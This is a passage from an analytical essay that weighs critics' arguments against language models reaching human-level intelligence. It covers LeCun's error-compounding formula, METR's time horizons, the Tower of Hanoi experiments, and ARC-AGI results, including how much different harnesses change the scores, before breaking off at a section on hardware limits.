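The theorem also gives no estimate of how long learning would take for situations of a particular size. At most, it shows that the time grows faster than any fixed power of n. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second could complete about 1.6 × 10^35 operations in the roughly five billion years the sun has left. If learning took 2ⁿ operations, it would take longer than that once n passed about 117. If it took 1.01ⁿ operations, n could be more than 8,000. Both rates are exponential, and the theorem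 does not establish which is closer to the truth, or how large n is for the situations that people deal with. To estimate how long the limit will last, van Rooij and Guest would need to know the growth rate and the size of n, and to forecast computing power. Without these, the forecast "within the foreseeable future" has to rest on evidence about actual systems.

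## LeCun and others on the limits of language models

Some of the best-known critics of language models agree with the companies that build them that machines can match human intelligence, but deny that enlarging present language models will achieve it. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of system. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models "can not approach human-level intelligence", but on the same slide he predicted that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. The limit he claimed therefore belongs to present methods. His main reasons were that language models know too little about the physical world, do not plan, and accumulate errors as they write.

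### What text leaves out

LeCun uses "world model" to mean something that predicts what would happen next, given the present state of the world and a possible action. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that a system most probably can't build a good world model by predicting words, because text carries too little information. He estimated that a large model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through sight, or 50 times as much. The child's figure assumes about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry 20 megabytes a second.

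LeCun's more recent version of the calculation, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, assumes only two megabytes a second for vision and 20 to 30 trillion tokens for the model. Both totals are now around 100 terabytes, so the child no longer takes in more data than the model. LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. If a fiftyfold change doesn't affect his conclusion, the number of bytes can't matter much to the argument. Raw bytes are also a poor measure, because most of what the eye takes in doesn't change from one moment to the next.

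LeCun's better point is that people don't write down what everyone already knows. Lex Fridman suggested that a model could still work out gravity from jokes about spilled drinks. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn by watching is not in text. He may be right about much of it, but text does contain some structure that nobody spells out. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could then read the state of the board from inside the network.

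Most leading models now learn from images as well as text. In 2024 LeCun called such additions "hacks", because researchers typically trained a separate vision system and fed its output to the language model. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the pattern of a carpet still out of view, and LeCun says that ten years of training networks to predict every pixel ended in failure. A JEPA instead turns the visible and missing parts into abstract summaries and learns to predict one from the other, so it can leave out details such as the carpet's pattern. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim to have shown that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That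 would support his view of how best to learn about the world, though a better picture of the world is still far from human-level intelligence.

LeCun's favourite evidence is that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. He repeated this in November 2026, when Elon Musk took a claimed AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reader's reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The reply is partly fair, but few of those years involved driving, and LeCun is asking how people transfer so much from the rest of life. The example is strong evidence that present systems fall short of human-level intelligence if that includes physical tasks, but it is much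 less relevant if it doesn't.

### Planning an answer

LeCun told Fridman that a language model produces one token after another without planning its answer, much as a distracted person answers an easy question. This account is too simple even for ordinary language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They found that a representation of the rhyme word "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model was planning only a few words ahead, which is still far from planning a journey.

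LeCun also objected that the model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. He expected systems that can plan to appear within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models, which choose each token based on the ones before it. In his design, the system starts with an abstract representation of an answer and a score for how badly it fits the question, adjusts the representation until the score is low, and only then turns it into words. He considered it horribly inefficient to write many answers and keep the best instead.

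Six months later OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely. The model learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers and can write more for harder questions. This may well be inefficient, but the basic design hardly changed, since the model still produces one token at a time.

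In 2024 LeCun said that language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as calculators. By October 2026 he accepted that they do very well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those subjects, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His main objection now concerns the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or industrial sensor data.

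### The formula for accumulating errors

LeCun's third argument is mathematical. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, the chance that an answer is correct is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent after 10,000. The length at which half of all answers are correct is about 0.693 divided by the error rate, or 693 tokens here. Halving the error rate only doubles that length. LeCun concludes on his slide that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

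The algebra in LeCun's error-compounding argument is correct. According to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, it assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

If errors are not independent, the outcome can be worse or better. A model that has made a mistake may build on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this: the error rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the starting rate and c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later ones. If q and c are both 0.001, the rate has nearly tripled by step 1,000. The paper offers the formula only as an illustration and does not fit it to data, but *Why Exposure Bias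 Matters* (2022) had already measured errors accumulating in the language models of its day.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that most tokens are nearly certain once the context is clear, and that errors occur mainly at a few key tokens where the model makes a real choice. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with an error rate of 1 percent, and the rest have an error rate of one in a million. The whole text would be correct about 36 percent of the time. A text ten times as long with only twice as many key tokens would still be correct about 12 percent of the time, whereas the original formula would give about 0.004 percent. This depends on key tokens becoming rarer as texts get longer, which is plausible for a wordy report but less so for a long proof in which every line requires a new decision.

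The assumption that errors are permanent matters more, and whether it holds depends on what e measures. It could be the rate of all wrong tokens, or only of those after which no correct answer is possible. In the first case, 0.1 percent may be realistic, but a wrong token need not ruin the answer, because the model can correct it a few lines later. In the second, errors are permanent by definition, but e may be extremely small. The argument looks alarming only if it combines the error rate from the first meaning with the permanence from the second. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) does derive a form of exponential decay, but it counts drift only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the target.

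Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, the system has a chance e of leaving the track if it is on it, and a chance r of returning if it is off. In the long run, it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. If e is 0.1 percent and r is 1 percent, this is about 91 percent, whether after 10,000 steps or 10 million. Miranda proposes the comparison as an experiment and reports no results, so the 91 percent is not a measurement. But it shows how much the outcome depends on r, which is zero in LeCun's formula.

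### Can a model learn to correct itself?

In an early exchange reproduced in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a defender of LeCun gave the example of a model that writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing a kind of text absent from its training data, and its next moves make even less sense. To learn to recover, it would need a huge collection of its own mistakes followed by corrections. The commenter thought this collection would probably never exist, because people would have to write it and it would be many times bigger than the internet.

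The writer Gwern replied that models which reason in writing already correct their own wrong answers, so the probability of error can fall as a text gets longer. This disproves the claim that errors can only increase, but not the claim that models eventually fail.

The commenter's account of what was missing was quite accurate, but the forecast was wrong, because people did not have to write the corrections. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and in mathematics and programming a computer can check the results. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model trained this way began to review its earlier steps without any examples of how to do so. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that a model still cannot delete what it has written, and proposes a way to erase and rewrite faulty passages. Checking is also much harder in subjects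 where no program can tell whether an answer is right.

### METR's time horizons

If the error rate stayed fixed, real systems would fail on long tasks. The research organisation METR tests how long a task AI systems can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks lasting from a few seconds to several hours, most of them in software. They had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

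The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. That is about a 270-fold increase in three years. By LeCun's formula, the error rate per unit of work must have fallen by about the same factor. He was right that halving the error rate only doubles the length, but developers have halved it repeatedly. The formula sets no ceiling on length unless the error rate has a floor, and LeCun gave no reason to think that it does.

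METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are that long. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizon measures how long the work takes people, not how long a model can work unattended. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much office work.

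The horizon is far shorter when higher reliability is required. METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures can be used to test the formula. If the error rate is constant, the 80 percent horizon should be log 0.8/log 0.5, or about a third, of the 50 percent horizon. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a constant rate fitted METR's earlier data fairly well. For Claude Opus 4.5, however, a constant rate predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. The model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard. The 80 percent horizon matters more to anyone who needs dependable work, and it is the best evidence that something like LeCun's worry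 is still justified.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. They compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without a long chain of thought, using four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

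The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

A sudden collapse is what LeCun's formula predicts when the number of moves doubles with each disk and one wrong move counts as failure:

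| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically never | 2% |

A model that makes the right move 99 percent of the time would therefore seem to lose the ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, roughly where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. This explanation is incomplete, because the same model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after a few in a puzzle about crossing a river. The Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so familiarity probably helped.

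Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author, raised two objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The first was that the models had to write out every move, and the larger towers needed more tokens than the limit allowed. The second was that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models' answers counted as failures. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote correct ones.

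The second objection is decisive for those puzzles. The first is only partly right, because 255 moves take a few thousand tokens and the limit was 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated both experiments. Models had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work in short stages, but they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

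Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small language model the rule for finding the next move, showed it only the current position, and asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all agree, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about ((1 − p)/p)^k. If p is 99 percent and k is 4, this is about one in a hundred million, so a million moves succeed about 99 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one vote to the next. Under the same assumption, LeCun's formula predicts that long answers will almost always fail, but independence also makes errors easy to remove by voting. However, people had to supply the rule and divide up the task, which is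 the difficult part of most real work.

### Marcus on going beyond the training examples

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly outside their training distribution. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. Given 0011, it produces 0010, because the output for the last digit was only ever trained to be 0. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus concludes that networks need to be combined with symbols and explicit rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Like LeCun, he thinks that human-level machines are possible.

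The copying example no longer applies to language models, because attention lets them copy an unfamiliar word from earlier in the text. Marcus's general complaint is harder to dismiss, and he saw Apple's results as a new instance of it. He found it absurd to expect AGI from systems that could not reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon's programs had solved in the 1950s. He admitted that many people also fail the puzzle with eight disks, but said that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher standard than matching people.

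Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues more broadly that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II but could not adapt to maps it had not trained on, which even weak human players manage easily. If Sublime is right, LeCun's alternative will fail too, because a JEPA is also a deep neural network.

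### Is a reasoning model a new method?

Whether events have refuted these critics depends on how one defines the method they criticised. LeCun's slides define an autoregressive language model as one that outputs one token after another, usually with a transformer. Reasoning models fit that definition, so their success in mathematics counts against what he said about the subject in 2024 and against his expectation that such abilities would need an extremely different blueprint. The narrower claim that more text and more weights would not be enough has not been refuted, because the largest gains in reasoning came with a new kind of training.

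In December 2023 Patel wrote an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic said that the supply of good text was about 100,000 times too small, and that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right about language models "and anything even roughly in that vein". Both sides treated reinforcement learning as part of the approach in dispute, so its later success favours the believer.

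Tool use is a less clear case. A model that writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi leaves the steps to an ordinary computer, which carries them out exactly. In 2025 Marcus said such systems vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He has a point, since the symbolic part does what he said networks do badly. But in his proposals engineers design the symbolic part, while here the network determines what program to write and when to run it, which it learned to do in training. Relying on tools also does not necessarily show that a network is the wrong design, since human brains rely on paper and calculators too.

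If critics classify reasoning training and tools as a new method, then their arguments from 2023 and 2024 were about the old method, and they need new ones to show that today's systems will fall short. LeCun now has such an argument, based on the physical world, and he has not softened his conclusion. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that this type of technology is not a viable path ("pas un chemin viable") to systems with an intelligence similar to that of humans (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026).

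### What other experts expect

Many researchers agreed with LeCun, at least in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of those who answered the question, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach, and reasoning models had been available for only a few months. Someone who thought reinforcement learning would provide what scaling lacked could have answered "unlikely" without being sceptical of the systems of 2026.

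In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AGI would arrive. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecast of 2050 is compatible both with LeCun's view that a new design must come first and with slow, steady improvement of the present one.

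## ARC-AGI as a test of what present systems lack

Marcus complained that neural networks cope badly with anything unlike their training examples. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test designed to measure this weakness.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice, which he called generalisation difficulty. Roughly,

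intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying their own knowledge or more training data. Chollet imagined a table that stores a good response to each of an enormous number of situations and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well and still be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

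Chollet did not claim that this was the only correct definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This weaker claim is enough to justify the test. People can learn unfamiliar mental tasks with very little practice, so a machine that can't do this lacks part of human-level intelligence.

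### One puzzle and its solution

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 by 30 cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

In a simplified version of one of the puzzles, a red bar moves straight towards a blue square and stops when they touch. The solver has to infer this rule from three examples. In the first, the bar starts near the top of the grid and moves down until it rests on the square near the bottom. That example alone would also fit a rule that red things fall. The other two rule this out, because the bar moves right when the square is on the right and up when the square is at the top. In the test grid, the square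 fills columns 1 and 2, and the bar fills columns 7 to 9 of the same rows, so the bar must move four columns left, to columns 3 to 5, and nothing else changes.

To solve this puzzle, you need to know that objects hold together and can touch. Other puzzles involve small numbers, simple geometry or things that seem to pursue a goal. Chollet limited the test to such basic knowledge, which psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. He left out language and facts about the world.

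François Chollet expected memorised skill to fail because every puzzle has its own rule and too few examples for ordinary training. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, since a developer might work out how a puzzle-generating program works. He also kept some of the puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them and build in the answers.

Chollet concluded that "current machine learning techniques" could not meaningfully approach the test. This was a claim about the methods of 2019, and he allowed that later forms of deep learning might generalise better. He thought a machine that solved the puzzles as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this "highly speculative". He also warned that the test might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen.

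### ARC-AGI-1 and the jump by o3

Two people who tried ARC-AGI's secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. The best program in a 2020 competition scored 20 percent. Language models then grew more than 10,000-fold, but the best score by any system in early 2024 was only about 34 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5 percent.

About half of the test could be solved by brute computing power instead of insight. Most of the successful programs of 2020 tried vast numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, and that year's entries together solved 49 percent of the secret puzzles.

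Scores first rose substantially in 2024, in a competition run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had founded with Mike Knoop. The winning program reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, adjusting its weights to each puzzle's examples before answering. In December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation.

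ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now estimates the cost at $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher. These figures depend on an assumed price for the model's output, and Chollet and colleagues earlier gave $200 and $20,000. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. Cost matters because the definition is about efficiency, though efficiency there is measured by practice rather than money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, reports efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems of similar accuracy.

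OpenAI had not revealed how o3 worked, so Chollet could only speculate. He thought an ordinary language model retrieves small programs it has memorised, while o3 combines such programs into a new one for each puzzle. It seemed to do this by searching through many possible chains of thought, with some way of judging which were promising. In the expensive setting it produced 1,024 samples per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained it on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped.

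Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He argued that GPT-4 could not have matched it with more computation, so he thought the old method was limited and the reasoning model used a new one. But he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to make tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

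### ARC-AGI-2 and training on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids, but its puzzles combine several rules, apply a rule differently depending on context, or define a symbol that the solver has to interpret. People took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average. Each puzzle in the final test was solved by at least two members of the public, but a typical person might not be able to solve them all. About three quarters of individual attempts succeeded.

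In May 2025 the best machine score on the new puzzles was 3.0 percent, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to be meaningful. The version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then scored 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, but only 3 percent on the new puzzles. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 92.5 percent on them, well above the success rate of the people who had tried them.

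Part of the improvement came from refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and tries again. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The score rose from 31 to 54 percent, and the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

Practice on similar puzzles probably helped too. ARC Prize gave its puzzles to models as grids of numbers, without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had raised the score.

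This is subtler than ordinary contamination, because a model can benefit without having seen the secret puzzles. A developer can have one model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of this kind are really new to the model. In 2019 Chollet chose puzzles he thought would be hard to generate artificially, but models can now generate them. By his formula, the same score indicates less intelligence if it took more practice to reach.

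The 2026 report concluded that reasoning models had made real progress but could reason well only in domains covered by their training. It described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the fixed puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

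Scores depend on how many actions a player uses. If a fairly efficient person finishes a level in *h* actions and a machine takes *a* actions, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. A machine that takes fewer actions than the person can earn a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

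The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. But in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public games.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to figures the foundation revised in April. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for another they knew. Sometimes they finished a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

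### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the program that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time with only its brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, a method called compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

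The foundation had originally ruled out special harnesses for official scores because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet distinguished such harnesses from general settings available to every customer, which he accepted as fair.

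ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep private reasoning and compact long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, here rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, for different amounts of reasoning:

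| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

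With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. With the Standard harness, even the highest setting doesn't make up for the lost memory.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models. The other score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because nobody erased the human testers' thoughts between moves. But memory can't explain all of Astra's improvement over Sol, because with similar settings Sol reached only 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier than the ones in Astra's test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, compared with Sol's 7.8 percent.

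With the Provider Adapter at the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need many more actions than people, and it acknowledged that this did not happen. Astra was still far more expensive than people. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game, while human testers were paid about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

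The count of actions also leaves out practice before the test, which Chollet's definition includes. The foundation made the secret games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of practice. But a score can't show how much a model has already learned from similar games, and people also bring years of experience with games and screens.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. The real world is more complicated and open-ended than the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

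### A real gap or a moving standard?

Each time machines have come close to mastering one version, ARC Prize has said that they still aren't AGI and has moved on to a harder test. Some of the ideas for these changes predate the machines' success, though the pattern can look like moving the standard whenever somebody meets it. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when machines were still doing badly on the first version. In 2019, Chollet had also listed the lack of interaction as a weakness and suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and get feedback.

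The new versions also revealed weaknesses that the old ones did not. The released version of o3 solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 and almost none of ARC-AGI-2, although untrained people could do both. The evidence therefore favours a real gap between people and AI systems on the second and third versions. But the systems caught up after about five years on the first version, 16 months on the second and less than six months on the third.

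The next version may not measure the same kind of gap. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Both may well be worth testing, but most people can't design AI systems, so failing at self-improvement would not show that a machine falls short of human-level intelligence.

Chollet's criterion for AGI, that no one can devise a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, is also hard to apply, because such a task may exist even if designers can't think of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate problem that the tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Failure at tasks that people find easy is therefore stronger evidence of a gap between machines and people than success is of human-level intelligence.

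A fair test between the two readings would give Astra, without further training, new secret tasks that most untrained people can do at the first attempt. The designers would fix the pass mark in advance and let Astra keep its reasoning, so that nobody could blame a failure on the harness. If Astra failed, it would have a real gap that the earlier tests had missed. If it passed, and independent teams also couldn't find easy tasks that it failed, it would be reasonable to say that this gap had closed, and demanding something harder first would be moving the standard. A pass by a later model would be less informative, because its developers could have trained it on similar tasks.

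*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that solves a puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1 set can use the same rule in closely related tasks. People who understand the rule for the moving red bar can also say which of several grids breaks it, or draw a new example. If a system gave the right output but failed these related tasks, its high score would overstate what it had learned.

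## Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

The systems that caught up with ARC Prize's tests owe much of their progress to faster chips and larger data centres. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that this source of progress was nearly exhausted. He complained that people discuss AGI as purely abstract and forget that "computation is physical".

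Dettmers accepts that present AI is useful. A month later, in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (2026), he advised readers to learn to work with agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. He also described a failure of his own, an automated email system that was slower than Gmail.

### Moving data and calculating with it

Neural networks run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A chip also has to fetch the numbers it calculates with. Dettmers argues that smaller transistors have made calculating very efficient but have done much less for fetching. His example is the cache, a small memory close to a processor's calculating units. Processors have several caches made with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their contents are further away. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University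 estimated that fetching a number from main memory takes over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, a leading GPU of 2025, can do about 2.5 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision, each an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. It can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so to run at full speed it must do about 312 operations for every byte it reads. But when a language model writes one token for one user, the chip reads each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3 percent of its maximum speed. If it uses each weight it reads for 100 users at once, it can in theory reach about 32 percent.

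Dettmers calls computing speed that the memory can't keep up with "useless FLOPS". He also thinks the transformer is close to the best possible design for real chips, because it combines the simplest ways of processing nearby information and bringing in distant information. He knows the hardware well, but he doesn't prove this judgement.

Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for her own brain and her baby's if both were larger, and that digital computers are close to a similar limit. The comparison is weak, because the limit on the brain comes from what one body can digest, whereas a data centre can use as much electricity as its owner can buy. The brain also shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, so an argument from physics can only apply to particular kinds of machine.

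### Linear progress at exponential cost

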